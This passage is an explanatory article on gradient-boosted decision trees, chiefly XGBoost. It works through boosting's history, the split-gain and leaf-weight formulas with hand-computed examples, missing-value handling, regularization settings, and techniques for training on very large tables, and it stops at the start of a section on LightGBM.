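# Gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost: why they do well on tabular data and how far their predictions can be trusted

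## What are gradient-boosted trees?

Gradient-boosted decision trees, or boosted trees, are a machine-learning method for predicting one column of a table from the others. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. The open-source libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, described in papers from 2016, 2017 and 2018 respectively, account for most of the method's use. For about a decade, boosted trees were the usual first choice for prediction from tables, in jobs such as credit scoring and fraud detection. Neural networks pretrained on many tables have since overtaken them on small and medium-sized tables, though not in every case, and boosted trees are still widely used.

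### Tables, targets and scores

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns. Each row is one case, and the columns hold different kinds of values, such as amounts, dates, categories and yes-or-no answers. Here is an invented example with five rented flats.

| Flat | Floor area (m²) | District | Monthly rent (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | outer | 500 |
| 2 | 45 | centre | 1,030 |
| 3 | 60 | outer | 570 |
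| 4 | 80 | outer | 1,100 |
| 5 | 95 | centre | 1,300 |

Rent is the target, the column to predict. Floor area and district are the features, the columns used to predict it. A loss is a formula that computes a penalty from a prediction and the true value, and training a model means lowering the total penalty. The usual loss for a numerical target is squared error. If the model guesses 600 for flat 1, it is off by 100 and the penalty is 10,000.

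A model with enough trees can overfit, meaning that it reproduces the rows used for fitting almost exactly, noise included, and gets worse on new cases. A low loss on those rows is thus weak evidence that the model will do well on new ones. Practitioners therefore divide the rows into a training set for fitting the trees, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of trees, and a test set, used only at the end to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

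Many targets are yes-or-no outcomes, for which the model returns a probability. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0 or 1 outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64. Lower is better for both. AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so it measures only ranking. Halving every probability leaves the AUC unchanged, even if the model is then poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match observed frequencies.

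### One tree, and then many

A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, usually about one feature at a time. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives an example for credit applications. If the customer already has a loan with the bank, the bank refuses the application. If not, it refuses customers with a balance below 10,354.5 and approves the others only if they are older than 26.5. Each path ends in a leaf, and the tree's depth is the number of questions on the longest path, here three.

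Each leaf of a boosted tree holds a number rather than a category. The tree's questions divide the possible inputs into boxes, and every case in the same box gets the same number. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries each feature and each threshold, keeps the split that lowers the error most, and repeats the search in each of the two resulting groups. It never revises an earlier split, because searching all possible trees would take far too long.

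A single tree is rarely accurate enough, and there are two well-known ways of combining many. One, the random forest, grows the trees independently. In Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), each tree gets its own random sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The trees grow to full size, and the forest takes their majority vote or, for numerical targets, the average of their predictions. Because of the randomness, the trees make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. Breiman proved that the forest's error converges to a limit as trees are added, so adding trees does not cause overfitting.

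Boosting builds its trees in sequence, and each depends on all those before it. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* stresses that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model, a collection of trees whose outputs are added up, and that only the training differs. That difference matters a lot in practice, because each boosted tree is trained to correct the error left by the current sum, and once the real error is gone, further trees start to fit noise.

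### From AdaBoost to gradients

Boosting began in learning theory, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that does slightly better than guessing could be made as accurate as you like. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it could, but the early algorithms were awkward to use. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire first presented in 1995 and published in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997), was the version that became widely used. They illustrate boosting with a gambler who consults a racing expert. The expert cannot state a complete betting system, but for any particular set of races he can offer a rule of thumb, such as backing the horse with the best odds. Boosting is a way of choosing which races to show him next and combining his rules.

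AdaBoost does this with weights on the training rows, as *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) explains. All rows start with equal weight. Suppose the first simple rule gets 30 percent of them wrong. Its vote in the final decision is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.42, and the algorithm multiplies the weight of each misclassified row by about 1.53 and that of each correct row by about 0.65. The misclassified 30 percent then carry half of the total weight, so the next rule has to deal with them. If every rule has a weighted error of 40 percent or less, the theory guarantees a training error below 2 percent after 200 rounds.

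Breiman compared the two approaches on about twenty datasets. On 214 glass samples, individual trees from his forest misclassified 36.9 percent, the whole forest 20.6 percent and AdaBoost 22.0 percent. On a much larger letter-recognition set, the figures were 19.8, 3.5 and 3.4 percent. In both cases, the error rates of the forest and AdaBoost were much closer to each other than to that of the individual trees.

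Several researchers then noticed that each round of AdaBoost's reweighting takes a step downhill on an exponential loss. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, generalized this into the gradient boosting machine, which accepts any loss that has a derivative.

For each training row, with true value y and current model output F, the algorithm computes how fast the loss changes as F rises. This slope is the gradient, and its negative gives the direction to move F to reduce the loss. Adjusting each prediction separately would work for the training rows but not for new ones. Friedman's solution was to fit a small tree to the negative gradients by least squares, using the features as inputs. The tree gives a value for any input, so adding it to the model changes the predictions for new rows as well as training rows. Once the tree's groups of rows are fixed, the algorithm sets each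 leaf's value to the constant that most lowers the actual loss on its rows.

With squared error, fitting a tree to the negative gradient is the same as fitting it to the current errors. If the loss is (y − F)²/2, where the half simplifies the algebra, its slope with respect to F is −(y − F). The negative of that slope is the residual, y − F, which is the amount by which the prediction falls short.

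The loss function determines the values each new tree is fitted to. For yes-or-no targets and log-loss, the negative gradient is the outcome minus the predicted probability, so if the model gave a positive case a probability of 0.3, the next tree is fitted to 0.7 for that case. The trees add up to a score on a log-odds scale, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. For absolute error, each tree is fitted only to the signs of the residuals, +1 or −1, and each leaf takes the median residual of its rows. The choice of loss matters when the data contain extreme values. Friedman simulated 100 problems with extremely heavy-tailed noise, and boosting on squared error did 365 percent worse on average than the best of the three losses he tried, while absolute error did 4 percent worse. With well-behaved noise, squared error was the best choice. XGBoost uses the second derivative of the loss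 as well as the gradient when it builds each tree.

### Two rounds by hand

The five flats are enough to work through the method by hand. This example uses squared error, trees with a single split, and a learning rate of 0.5, so the model adds only half of each tree's output.

The starting prediction is the mean rent, €900, for every flat. The residuals are −400, +130, −330, +200 and +400. The first tree uses the split that can reduce the sum of squared errors most. If a split puts n₁ rows on one side and n₂ on the other, with mean residuals m₁ and m₂, the sum can fall by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (m₁ − m₂)². This fall in the training objective is the split's gain. Splitting at 70 m² gives three small flats with a mean residual of −200 and two large ones with a mean of +300, so the gain is 6/5 × 500² = 300,000. Splitting by district gives about 234,000, and no other area threshold gives more than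 200,000. Tree 1 therefore predicts −200 for flats below 70 m² and +300 for the rest. At half strength, it lowers the predicted rent by €100 for the small flats and raises it by €150 for the large ones.

The residuals are now −300, +230, −230, +50 and +250, and the algorithm searches for the best split on these. This time splitting by district gives the largest gain. The two central flats have a mean residual of +240 and the three outer ones −160, for a gain of 192,000, compared with 112,500 for the best area threshold. Tree 2 therefore adds €120 in the centre and subtracts €80 elsewhere.

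| Flat | Rent | Start | Error | After tree 1 | Error | After tree 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 900 | −400 | 800 | −300 | 720 | −220 |
| 2 | 1,030 | 900 | +130 | 800 | +230 | 920 | +110 |
| 3 | 570 | 900 | −330 | 800 | −230 | 720 | −150 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 900 | +200 | 1,050 | +50 | 970 | +130 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 900 | +400 | 1,050 | +250 | 1,170 | +130 |

The root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical error in euros, falls from 312 to 228 after tree 1 and to 153 after tree 2. Some individual predictions still get worse along the way. Tree 1 makes the prediction for flat 2 worse because that flat is small but central, and tree 2 undoes part of tree 1's improvement for flat 4. Each tree lowers the overall error, and later trees can correct the predictions it made worse. With only two trees, a new flat gets one of four predictions, €720, €920, €970 or €1,170,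 depending on which side of each split it falls. With hundreds of trees, the steps between predictions become fine enough to follow quite complicated patterns.

### Learning rate, number of trees, depth

The learning rate sets how much of each tree goes into the sum. A lower rate makes each correction smaller, so the model needs more trees to reach the same fit. Friedman measured this trade-off in a simulation with 5,000 training rows and ten features. At a learning rate of 1, the error on fresh data reached its minimum after 15 trees, at 0.48 of the error of the best constant guess. The minimum was 0.32 after 146 trees at a rate of 0.125, and still 0.32 after 855 trees at 0.03. Lowering the rate therefore helped a great deal up to a point, after which it only added computing time. Friedman found that shrinking the finished model all at once did almost nothing, and he called the success of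 shrinking each step a mystery. XGBoost's default rate is 0.3.

The number of trees controls how closely the model fits the training data. A model with too few trees misses real patterns. Adding too many makes it fit noise, whereas adding more trees to a random forest does not.

A tree of depth d can combine at most d features. One-split trees, like the two above, can only add up separate effects, so the centre adds €200 compared with the outer district (+120 against −80) whether the flat has 30 m² or 95. A tree of depth two can split on area and then on district, and so give large central flats their own premium. Friedman compared tree sizes on 100 random problems. On average, trees with two leaves had errors 23 percent higher than the best size for each problem, trees with three leaves 16 percent higher, and trees with 6, 11 or 21 leaves between 2 and 4 percent higher. Small trees were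 sometimes the most accurate, when the underlying pattern was simple, but they were a risky choice. The default maximum depth in XGBoost is 6, which allows up to 64 leaves.

With early stopping, the user doesn't have to guess the number of trees in advance. The software scores the model on the validation set after each new tree and ends training when the score has not improved for a set number of rounds, say 50. The examples in XGBoost's *Callback Functions* show that the user has to supply a validation set, a metric and that number of rounds. XGBoost also has an option to discard the trees added after the best round. Because the validation rows helped to choose the model, its score on them is a little too favorable, and an unbiased estimate has to come from the test set.

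Deciding when to stop training based on accuracy can produce many more trees, and worse probabilities, than deciding based on log-loss. In Friedman's simulation of a yes-or-no target, at a learning rate of 1, log-loss was lowest after 20 trees, but the error rate kept falling until tree 436. The extra trees made the sizes of the scores worse but improved their signs, which alone determine the yes-or-no classification.

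## How does XGBoost decide what each tree looks like?

To build a tree, a boosting algorithm has to choose where to split and what number to put in each leaf. Friedman's gradient boosting machine used a different criterion for each choice. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the library, derives both choices from one objective that also penalizes complicated trees.

### The objective

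For a model made of several trees, the quantity that training tries to lower is

objective = Σ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + Σ Ω(f), with Ω(f) = γT + ½λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_T²)

The first sum runs over the training rows and adds up the loss l between each true value yᵢ and the model's current output ŷᵢ. The second runs over the trees. T is the number of leaves in a tree, and w₁ to w_T are its leaf weights, the numbers its leaves add to the model's output. Each leaf adds γ to the objective, whatever it contains, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If γ and λ are both zero, the objective reduces to that of ordinary gradient boosting. Chen and Guestrin present the penalties as a minor improvement and credit earlier work by Friedman and colleagues for the second-order method described next.

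Optimizing all the trees together is not feasible, so the algorithm keeps the existing trees fixed and looks for the one new tree f that lowers the objective most. The loss on a row is then l(y, ŷ + f), where f stands for whatever the new tree adds for that row. With log-loss, no simple formula gives the best f. Chen and Guestrin therefore replace the loss curve near the current output with a parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature there (a second-order Taylor expansion):

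l(y, ŷ + f) ≈ l(y, ŷ) + g·f + ½h·f²

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the current output, and h is the second derivative, called the Hessian, which measures how fast that slope changes. When h is large, the curve bends sharply and a short step is enough to reach the bottom. For squared error (with the factor ½), g is ŷ − y and h is 1 for every row, and the parabola matches the loss exactly. For log-loss, g = p − y and h = p(1 − p), where p is the current predicted probability. In this case h peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

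The loss affects how XGBoost builds a tree only through g and h, its first and second derivatives for each row. According to XGBoost's documentation, this is why the library supports custom losses. The user supplies the two derivatives, and the code that builds the trees stays the same.

### The best leaf weight and the gain of a split

All rows in a leaf receive the same weight w. Write G for the sum of their gradients and H for the sum of their Hessians. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the new tree, the leaf contributes G·w + ½(H + λ)w² + γ to the objective. That is again a parabola, and its lowest point is at

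w* = −G / (H + λ)

For squared error, −G is the sum of the residuals and H is the number of rows, so with λ = 0 the best weight is the mean residual. Setting λ to 1, the library's default, has the same effect as adding one imaginary row with a residual of zero to the leaf. This shrinks the weight proportionally more when fewer rows support it. In the rent example, the residuals of the three small flats sum to −600, so their leaf weight changes from −200 to −600/4 = −150. A leaf with one row would get half of that row's residual, and a leaf with 100 rows would get 99 percent of the mean.

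Putting w* back into the objective gives the lowest value that a tree of a given shape can reach:

tree score = −½ Σ Gⱼ² / (Hⱼ + λ) + γT

A lower score is better. Positive and negative gradients in a leaf cancel before G is squared, so a leaf contributes a lot when the predictions for all its rows need to move in the same direction, and nothing when half need to go up and half down by the same amount.

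A split replaces one leaf with two. Its gain is the score before the split minus the score after it:

gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

The subscripts stand for the left and right sides of the split. The gain is how much the two new leaves can reduce the objective, minus how much the undivided leaf could have reduced it, minus the penalty for adding a leaf. If the gain is negative, the split makes the objective worse.

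With squared error and no penalties, this is half the gain calculated for the flats, so it ranks the splits in the same order. The penalty λ changes some gains more than others. Raising it from 0 to 1 cuts the gain of the split at 70 m² by 30 percent, from 150,000 to 105,000. The gain of a split that separates flat 1 from the other four falls by 44 percent, because one of its leaves holds only one row.

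### The exact greedy search, with log-loss

Suppose four rows have the values 3, 5, 8 and 9 for some feature, and the first two are positive cases and the last two negative. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 for every row, which is 0 on the log-odds scale. Each positive row has g = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and each negative row has g = +0.5, while h is 0.25 for all four. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.

The exact greedy algorithm sorts the rows by the feature and goes through them in order. At each step it moves one row from the right side of the split to the left and adds that row's g and h to the running totals G_L and H_L. It subtracts these from the totals for the whole group to get G_R and H_R, then uses the formula to calculate the gain.

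| Threshold between | G_L | H_L | G_R | H_R | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.171 |
| 5 and 8 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 8 and 9 | −0.5 | 0.75 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.171 |

The algorithm chooses the middle threshold, which separates the classes. It can evaluate every threshold of a feature in one pass over the sorted rows. With more features, it would repeat the pass for each one and take the best split overall.

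The left leaf gets the weight −(−1)/(0.5 + 1) = +0.667 and the right leaf −0.667. With a learning rate of 0.3, the model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of rows in the left leaf and subtracts 0.2 in the right. The predicted probability for the two positive rows rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + e^−0.2), about 0.55, and for the negative rows it falls to about 0.45. The average log-loss drops from 0.693 to 0.598. A second tree with the same split would use the new gradients, −0.45 and +0.45, and raise the probability for the positive rows to about 0.59.

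XGBoost's printed output scales some of these numbers differently. According to AMD's *Exploring XGBoost*, a walkthrough of the source code, the leaf values in a printed tree already include the learning rate, so these two would appear as +0.2 and −0.2. In a 2015 Stack Overflow thread, *how is xgboost quality calculated*, dataShrimp recomputed a printed gain by hand and found that the library left out both the factor ½ and γ. By that calculation, this split would show a gain of about 1.333. Choosing γ by its effect on validation data is safer than working it out from the formula.

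### Why the library would refuse this split

With its default settings, XGBoost would not make the split. Both leaves have a Hessian sum of 0.5, below the default minimum of 1 set by the parameter min_child_weight. The tree would stay a single leaf. Since the gradients cancel, that leaf would have a weight of zero, and every prediction would remain at 0.5.

If there were eight rows instead of four, with four in each class, each leaf would have H = 1 and the split would be allowed. The leaf weights would also grow from ±0.667 to ±1, because λ has less effect when a leaf holds more data.

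For squared error, the Hessian sum is the number of rows. For log-loss, AMD describes it as an effective sample size, in which rows count for less the more confident the model already is. At a predicted probability of 0.5, four rows are enough to reach the default minimum of 1, but at 0.01 it takes just over a hundred. The default can therefore rule out fairly large leaves when the outcome is rare, as with fraud, because most predictions are tiny. The minimum also limits further splitting as training goes on, because Hessians shrink as predictions in a region approach 0 or 1, until no split there has a large enough sum on each side.

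Such a minimum helps prevent extreme leaf weights, which can arise when H is small because H is in the denominator. Suppose a positive case to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 is alone in its leaf. It has g = −0.99 and h = 0.0099, so without any penalty the best weight is 100. Adding 100 to the log-odds makes the prediction practically certain, based on one row. The parabola approximates the loss well only near the current output, and a step of 100 is far outside that range. Setting λ to 1 reduces the weight to 0.98, and the minimum would forbid the leaf altogether. The minimum also helps avoid numerical errors, since according to a comment in XGBoost's source file *param.h*, the gain can become infinite or undefined when λ and the minimum are both zero.

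### Growing the rest of the tree

The algorithm repeats this search inside each new leaf until it reaches the maximum depth or no split is worthwhile. It chooses each split without considering later ones, so it can miss patterns that only a pair of splits would show. According to XGBoost's documentation, this approach fails in some edge cases. For example, suppose a target is positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes", all four combinations are equally common, and the starting probability is 0.5. Splitting on either feature then leaves equal numbers of positives and negatives on each side. Every G is zero, so every gain is zero and the algorithm makes no split, although two levels of splits would separate the classes perfectly. Real data are seldom so evenly balanced, and a slight imbalance can be enough for the algorithm to make the first split.

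When XGBoost applies γ also matters. In *Meaning of kRtEps*, a thread on XGBoost's forum, participants explain that while the tree was growing, a split only had to beat a threshold of 0.000001, which guards against rounding errors. They say γ was applied afterwards, in an optional pruning step that removed weak splits. Checking γ during growth is stricter, because it rejects a weak split even when a strong one would have followed beneath it.

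The 2016 paper starts with exact search, but current versions of XGBoost by default sort each feature's values into at most 256 bins and evaluate the same gain formula only at the boundaries between bins. This is much faster on large tables.

### Missing values

Real tables have missing values, and the question "is the floor area below 70 m²?" has no answer for a flat whose area nobody recorded. Chen and Guestrin therefore give each split a default direction, left or right, for rows with a missing value, learned from the training data. The algorithm makes two scans of the rows that have a value, counting all the rows without one on the right in one scan and on the left in the other. It keeps the threshold and direction that together give the highest gain.

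Suppose we add two more positive rows to the four above, both with the feature missing, and start again from 0.5. The middle threshold then has a gain of 1.133 if the new rows go left with the other positive rows, and 0.133 if they go right. The algorithm therefore sends missing values left, so this split raises the predicted probability of any new case whose value is missing. If the training data had no missing values in that feature, the two directions would tie, and a new case with a missing value would go to a side chosen without any evidence from the data.

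The same data can also produce different models depending on how they are stored. Many tables consist mostly of zeros, and software often saves memory by storing only the other entries. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the tree method treats the entries left out of such a sparse table as missing, but treats a stored zero as an ordinary value.

Statisticians call the general strategy "missing incorporated in attribute". Josse (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, compared it with several alternatives and recommended it for trees because it works whether or not missing values carry information about the target. Missing values often do carry such information, as in an example from *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) of a model that predicts brain injury in trauma patients partly from whether they take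 blood thinners. Patients with a severe brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so injury is more likely when the answer is missing.

A learned default direction can exploit this, but the pattern it learns reflects how people collected the data and holds only while values go missing for the same reasons. Catoire and colleagues call a change in those reasons a missingness shift and warn that it can be large enough to cancel the benefit of learning from missing values. One way to cause such a shift is to avoid gaps in the training data by including measurements that will not be available when the model is in use.

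Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, described how the meaning of a missing cholesterol result could change once a model is in use. A family doctor who thinks a patient has a low risk of heart disease may never order the test, so a missing result suggests low risk. Once doctors learn that the model uses cholesterol, they may test more people, and a missing result then no longer means the same thing. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients, about half of whom lacked the measurement for reasons related to their risk, and fitted a logistic regression with an extra variable indicating whether the measurement was missing.

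While the pattern of gaps stayed the same, the model had an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model fitted and tested on complete data. When the gaps became random, its AUC fell to 0.541, not much better than chance. When every patient had the measurement, its AUC was 0.663, but its predicted probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average. Multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, did worse than the marker under the original pattern (0.622) and better once the gaps were random (0.663).

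The data were artificial and the model was not a tree, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to XGBoost in practice. But the mechanism applies directly to XGBoost, because a default direction plays the same role as the marker.

Some changes in missing data don't do this kind of damage. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) notes that rates of missing data often depend on record-keeping policies and so differ between places and periods. In the paper's setting, a model that can see which values are missing faces only covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and target stays the same. Groenwold's example is worse because the gaps depended on an unrecorded cause of the disease, so the risk associated with a missing result changed when doctors changed whom they tested.

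Some modelers therefore prefer to hide the gaps. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, a study that has followed about half a million British volunteers. Missing measurements there were associated with later dementia. CatBoost, the software they used, can handle missing values, but they did not use this feature because the pattern might be specific to the study. They replaced each missing entry with a random draw from the recorded values in the same column. Filling the gaps with the column's mean would not have hidden them, since a flexible model can detect the repeated value.

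The score reached an AUC of 0.853 on 50,041 held-out participants, compared with 0.841 for the best earlier score tested. Those participants came from the same study, so the result does not show whether hiding the gaps helps in an ordinary clinic. If a hospital's testing habits are stable, hiding the gaps throws away useful information.

### Settings that restrain overfitting

XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* describes two general ways to control overfitting: limiting the model's complexity and adding randomness to training. The main settings and their default values are below.

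| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| eta (learning rate) | 0.3 | multiplies each leaf weight before the tree joins the sum |
| max_depth | 6 | limits the number of questions on any path |
| min_child_weight | 1 | sets the smallest Hessian sum allowed in a leaf |
| lambda (λ) | 1 | penalizes squared leaf weights |
| alpha | 0 | penalizes the absolute size of leaf weights |
| gamma (γ) | 0 | sets the gain that a split must bring |
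| max_delta_step | 0 (no cap) | limits the size of a single leaf weight |
| subsample | 1 | sets the share of rows drawn for each tree |
| colsample_bytree, _bylevel, _bynode | 1 | set the share of columns available per tree, level or split |

Only the first four have any effect by default. The user has to turn on both kinds of subsampling, the penalty per leaf and the cap on leaf weights.

The learning rate limits how much a single bad tree can harm the predictions. In the four-row example, a full step would have moved the predictions for the positive rows to 0.66 after one tree, while a learning rate of 0.3 moved them to 0.55. If the split had reflected only noise, later trees would have had a smaller error to correct.

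A depth limit caps how many features a tree can combine. It also keeps leaves from becoming too specific, because each extra question divides the rows into smaller groups, and a tree is more likely to fit noise in a small group.

γ and λ are easy to confuse. Raising γ removes splits whose gain is too small and leaves the weights of the remaining leaves as they were. Raising λ shrinks all the weights, most of all in leaves with a small Hessian sum, and because λ is also in the gain formula, it can change which split wins. The third penalty, alpha, moves G towards zero by a fixed amount before the division. With alpha at 0.25, the leaf weights in the example would be ±0.5 instead of ±0.667, and a leaf whose G was smaller than 0.25 in size would get a weight of exactly zero.

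The cap on leaf weights is mainly for yes-or-no targets with very few positive cases, where Hessians are tiny and weights can grow too large. For users who need correct probabilities, XGBoost's tuning notes suggest a cap of about 1 and advise against rebalancing the classes, which distorts the probabilities.

Row subsampling draws a new random part of the training set for each tree. If each tree gets half the rows, an unusual row directly influences only about half of the trees, and the trees' mistakes partly cancel out, as in a random forest. Column subsampling hides some of the features, so the trees cannot use a dominant feature for every important split and can make use of weaker ones. The three column settings multiply, so setting each to 0.5 with 64 features leaves 8 to choose from at each split, according to XGBoost's documentation.

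Chen and Guestrin reported that, according to users, column subsampling prevents overfitting even better than row subsampling. Their own results were mixed. On one million simulated particle collisions with 28 features, a 500-tree model had an AUC of 0.8245 when each tree used half of the columns and 0.8304 when each used all of them. On a web-search ranking task with 700 features, using half of the columns raised the ranking score from 0.7892 to 0.7913 and cut the time per tree from 0.83 to 0.51 seconds. They suggested that the physics data had only a few important features, so leaving any out made the predictions worse. These are small differences on two datasets, so they don't show that one setting suits every table.

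XGBoost defaults to λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.3, while LightGBM defaults to λ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, according to the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*. If neither is tuned, a comparison between them also reflects this difference in regularization.

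## How do these systems train on millions or billions of rows?

The exact greedy search reads the rows in sorted order for each feature, and sorting is the slowest part of tree learning, according to Chen and Guestrin. Sorting a million values takes about 20 million steps, because the number of steps grows with n log₂ n. A program that sorts again at every level of 500 trees of depth 8 does this 4,000 times per feature. With 28 features, sorting alone takes more than two trillion steps.

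### Sorting once

The 2016 version of XGBoost sorts each column once, before training, and keeps the sorted values of all the columns in memory as a block, each with its row number. To find the splits for one level of a tree, the program reads each column from start to end. For every row, it looks up the row's leaf and adds the row's gradient and Hessian to that leaf's running totals, so one pass through a column covers all the leaves.

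If the table has n rows and N non-missing entries, and the model has K trees of depth d, sorting at every level takes on the order of K·d·N·log n steps. With blocks, training takes on the order of K·d·N + N·log n steps, because the data is sorted only once. In the example above, that is about 4,020 steps per entry instead of 80,000.

The sorted layout can slow memory access. Gradients are stored in row order, but the scan reads them in order of feature value, so it jumps around in memory. Once the gradients no longer fit in the cache (a small, fast store for recently used data), the processor keeps waiting for main memory. XGBoost reduces the waiting by copying the gradients for a batch of rows into a small buffer before adding them up. On datasets of 10 million rows, this made the exact search about twice as fast.

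Because N includes only the entries that are present, skipping the missing ones can save a lot of time. Chen and Guestrin found that skipping them was more than 50 times faster than visiting every cell on 10,000 rows of Allstate insurance data with 4,227 columns. Most of those columns came from one-hot encoding, which replaces a category column with one yes-or-no column per category, so nearly all the entries were zero and could be skipped. Skipping would save almost no time on a table with few gaps or zeros.

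The best-known speed comparison used 500 trees of depth 8 and the one million simulated particle collisions from the previous section, on a 16-core machine. XGBoost took 0.68 seconds per tree and the Python library scikit-learn took 28.5, so the whole model took under six minutes with XGBoost and about four hours with scikit-learn. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.8304 and 0.8302. R's gbm package took only 1.03 seconds per tree, but it expands just one branch of each tree, and its AUC was 0.6224. These figures are from 2016, and scikit-learn has since added a much faster method based on the histograms described below.

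### Fewer thresholds, chosen by Hessian

Exact search is impractical when the data do not fit in memory or the rows are spread over several machines. For these cases XGBoost has an approximate search. It divides each feature's range into buckets, adds up the gradients and Hessians in each, and applies the gain formula only to thresholds at the bucket boundaries.

The obvious way to place the boundaries is at percentiles, with the same number of rows in every bucket. Chen and Guestrin instead gave every bucket about the same Hessian total. The reason lies in the parabola that approximates each row's loss. Completing the square gives

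g·f + ½h·f² = ½h·(f − (−g/h))² − g²/(2h)

The last term does not depend on the new tree's output f. Fitting the tree is therefore a least-squares problem in which each row has the target −g/h and the weight h. (The 2016 paper omits the target's minus sign.) Without penalties, the best leaf weight, −G/H, is the weighted average of these targets.

With log-loss, a positive row at a predicted probability of 0.5 has a target of 2 and a weight (its Hessian) of 0.25. At 0.99 its target is about 1 and its weight about 0.01, so it counts roughly a twenty-fifth as much. If ten rows sorted by some feature have five at 0.5 followed by five at 0.99, the halfway point by row count comes after the fifth row, but the halfway point by weight falls at the third. The weighted method puts more candidate thresholds where the model is unsure, because a badly placed threshold does the most harm there.

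A value's rank is the share of the total Hessian that comes from rows with smaller values, and neighboring candidate splits must differ in rank by less than a chosen ε. This gives roughly 1/ε candidates, or about 100 when ε is 0.01.

Finding exact percentiles would mean sorting again, so the software uses a quantile sketch, a short summary of a column that gives approximate percentiles. Earlier sketches assumed equally weighted rows, and Chen and Guestrin designed one for weighted rows, with a proof of its accuracy. Each machine summarizes its own rows, and the summaries can be merged. The error after merging two summaries is no larger than the larger of their two errors, and cutting a summary down to b + 1 points adds at most 1/b. If two machines each have an error of 0.01, the merged summary has an error of at most 0.01, and cutting it to 201 points raises that limit to 0.015.

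XGBoost can propose candidate split points once per tree or again after every split. On 10 million particle collisions, proposing them after every split needed fewer buckets to reach a given AUC. With enough buckets, the two methods were equally accurate, and both could match the exact search.

### Histograms

XGBoost's current default method sets the bin boundaries once, before the first tree, and replaces every value in the table with its bin number. With at most 256 bins, each number fits in a single byte.

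To split a leaf, the program builds a histogram for each feature by adding the gradient and Hessian of each row in the leaf to the totals for that row's bin. It then scans the bins from left to right, keeping the same running totals as the exact search. In *LightGBM*, Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017) report that the work of building the histograms is proportional to rows × features, and the work of finding the split to bins × features. At the root of a tree with one million rows and 28 features, that means 28 million additions but only about 7,000 gain calculations, while the exact search could need up to 28 million gain calculations.

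A leaf's histogram is the sum of its two children's histograms, so the program can build one for the smaller child and subtract it from the parent's to get the other. When the rows are split across machines, each machine can build a histogram from its own rows, and the machines can then add these together. The amount of data they exchange is proportional to the number of bins and doesn't depend on the number of rows.

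Binning prevents the model from splitting between two values in the same bin. With 256 equally full bins, each covers about 0.4 percent of the rows, and the model misses any pattern that depends on finer differences. The program sets the bins before it has made any predictions, so it has no Hessians to weight the rows by and counts them equally unless the user supplies weights. XGBoost still offers the older approximate method, which draws new boundaries for each tree.

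### Data on disk and on many machines

For tables larger than memory, Chen and Guestrin split the rows into blocks on disk. A separate thread reads the next block while the processor works on the current one. Reading from disk still takes most of the time, so XGBoost compresses each column and decompresses it while loading. It stores each row's number as a 16-bit distance from the start of the block, which limits a block to 65,536 rows. That size also worked well in memory. Smaller blocks left each processor core with too little work, and with larger ones the gradients no longer fitted in the cache. Sharding, which spreads the blocks over several disks with a reading thread for each, speeds up loading further.

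"XGBoost: A Scalable Tree Boosting System" tests training from disk on a log of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo, with 1.7 billion rows and more than a terabyte of data. On one cloud machine with 60 GB of memory and two disks, the basic version ran out of disk space beyond 200 million rows. Compressing the data made training about three times as fast, and using the second disk doubled the speed again. With both changes, the machine processed all 1.7 billion rows.

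A cluster of four machines with 30 GB of memory each could also handle the full dataset, and adding machines cut the time slightly more than proportionally because each one added memory for holding files. With 32 machines, XGBoost was more than ten times as fast per round as Spark MLlib, the machine-learning library of a general data-processing system, and 2.2 times as fast as the H2O library. Both competitors needed all the data in memory and could handle only part of the dataset. The comparison measured speed over ten rounds of boosting, so it gives little evidence of how accurate a model trained on so many rows would be.

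### LightGBM: less work per histogram

Building histograms takes time proportional to rows × features, so Microsoft's LightGBM is designed to reduce both numbers. It also grows its trees in a different order.

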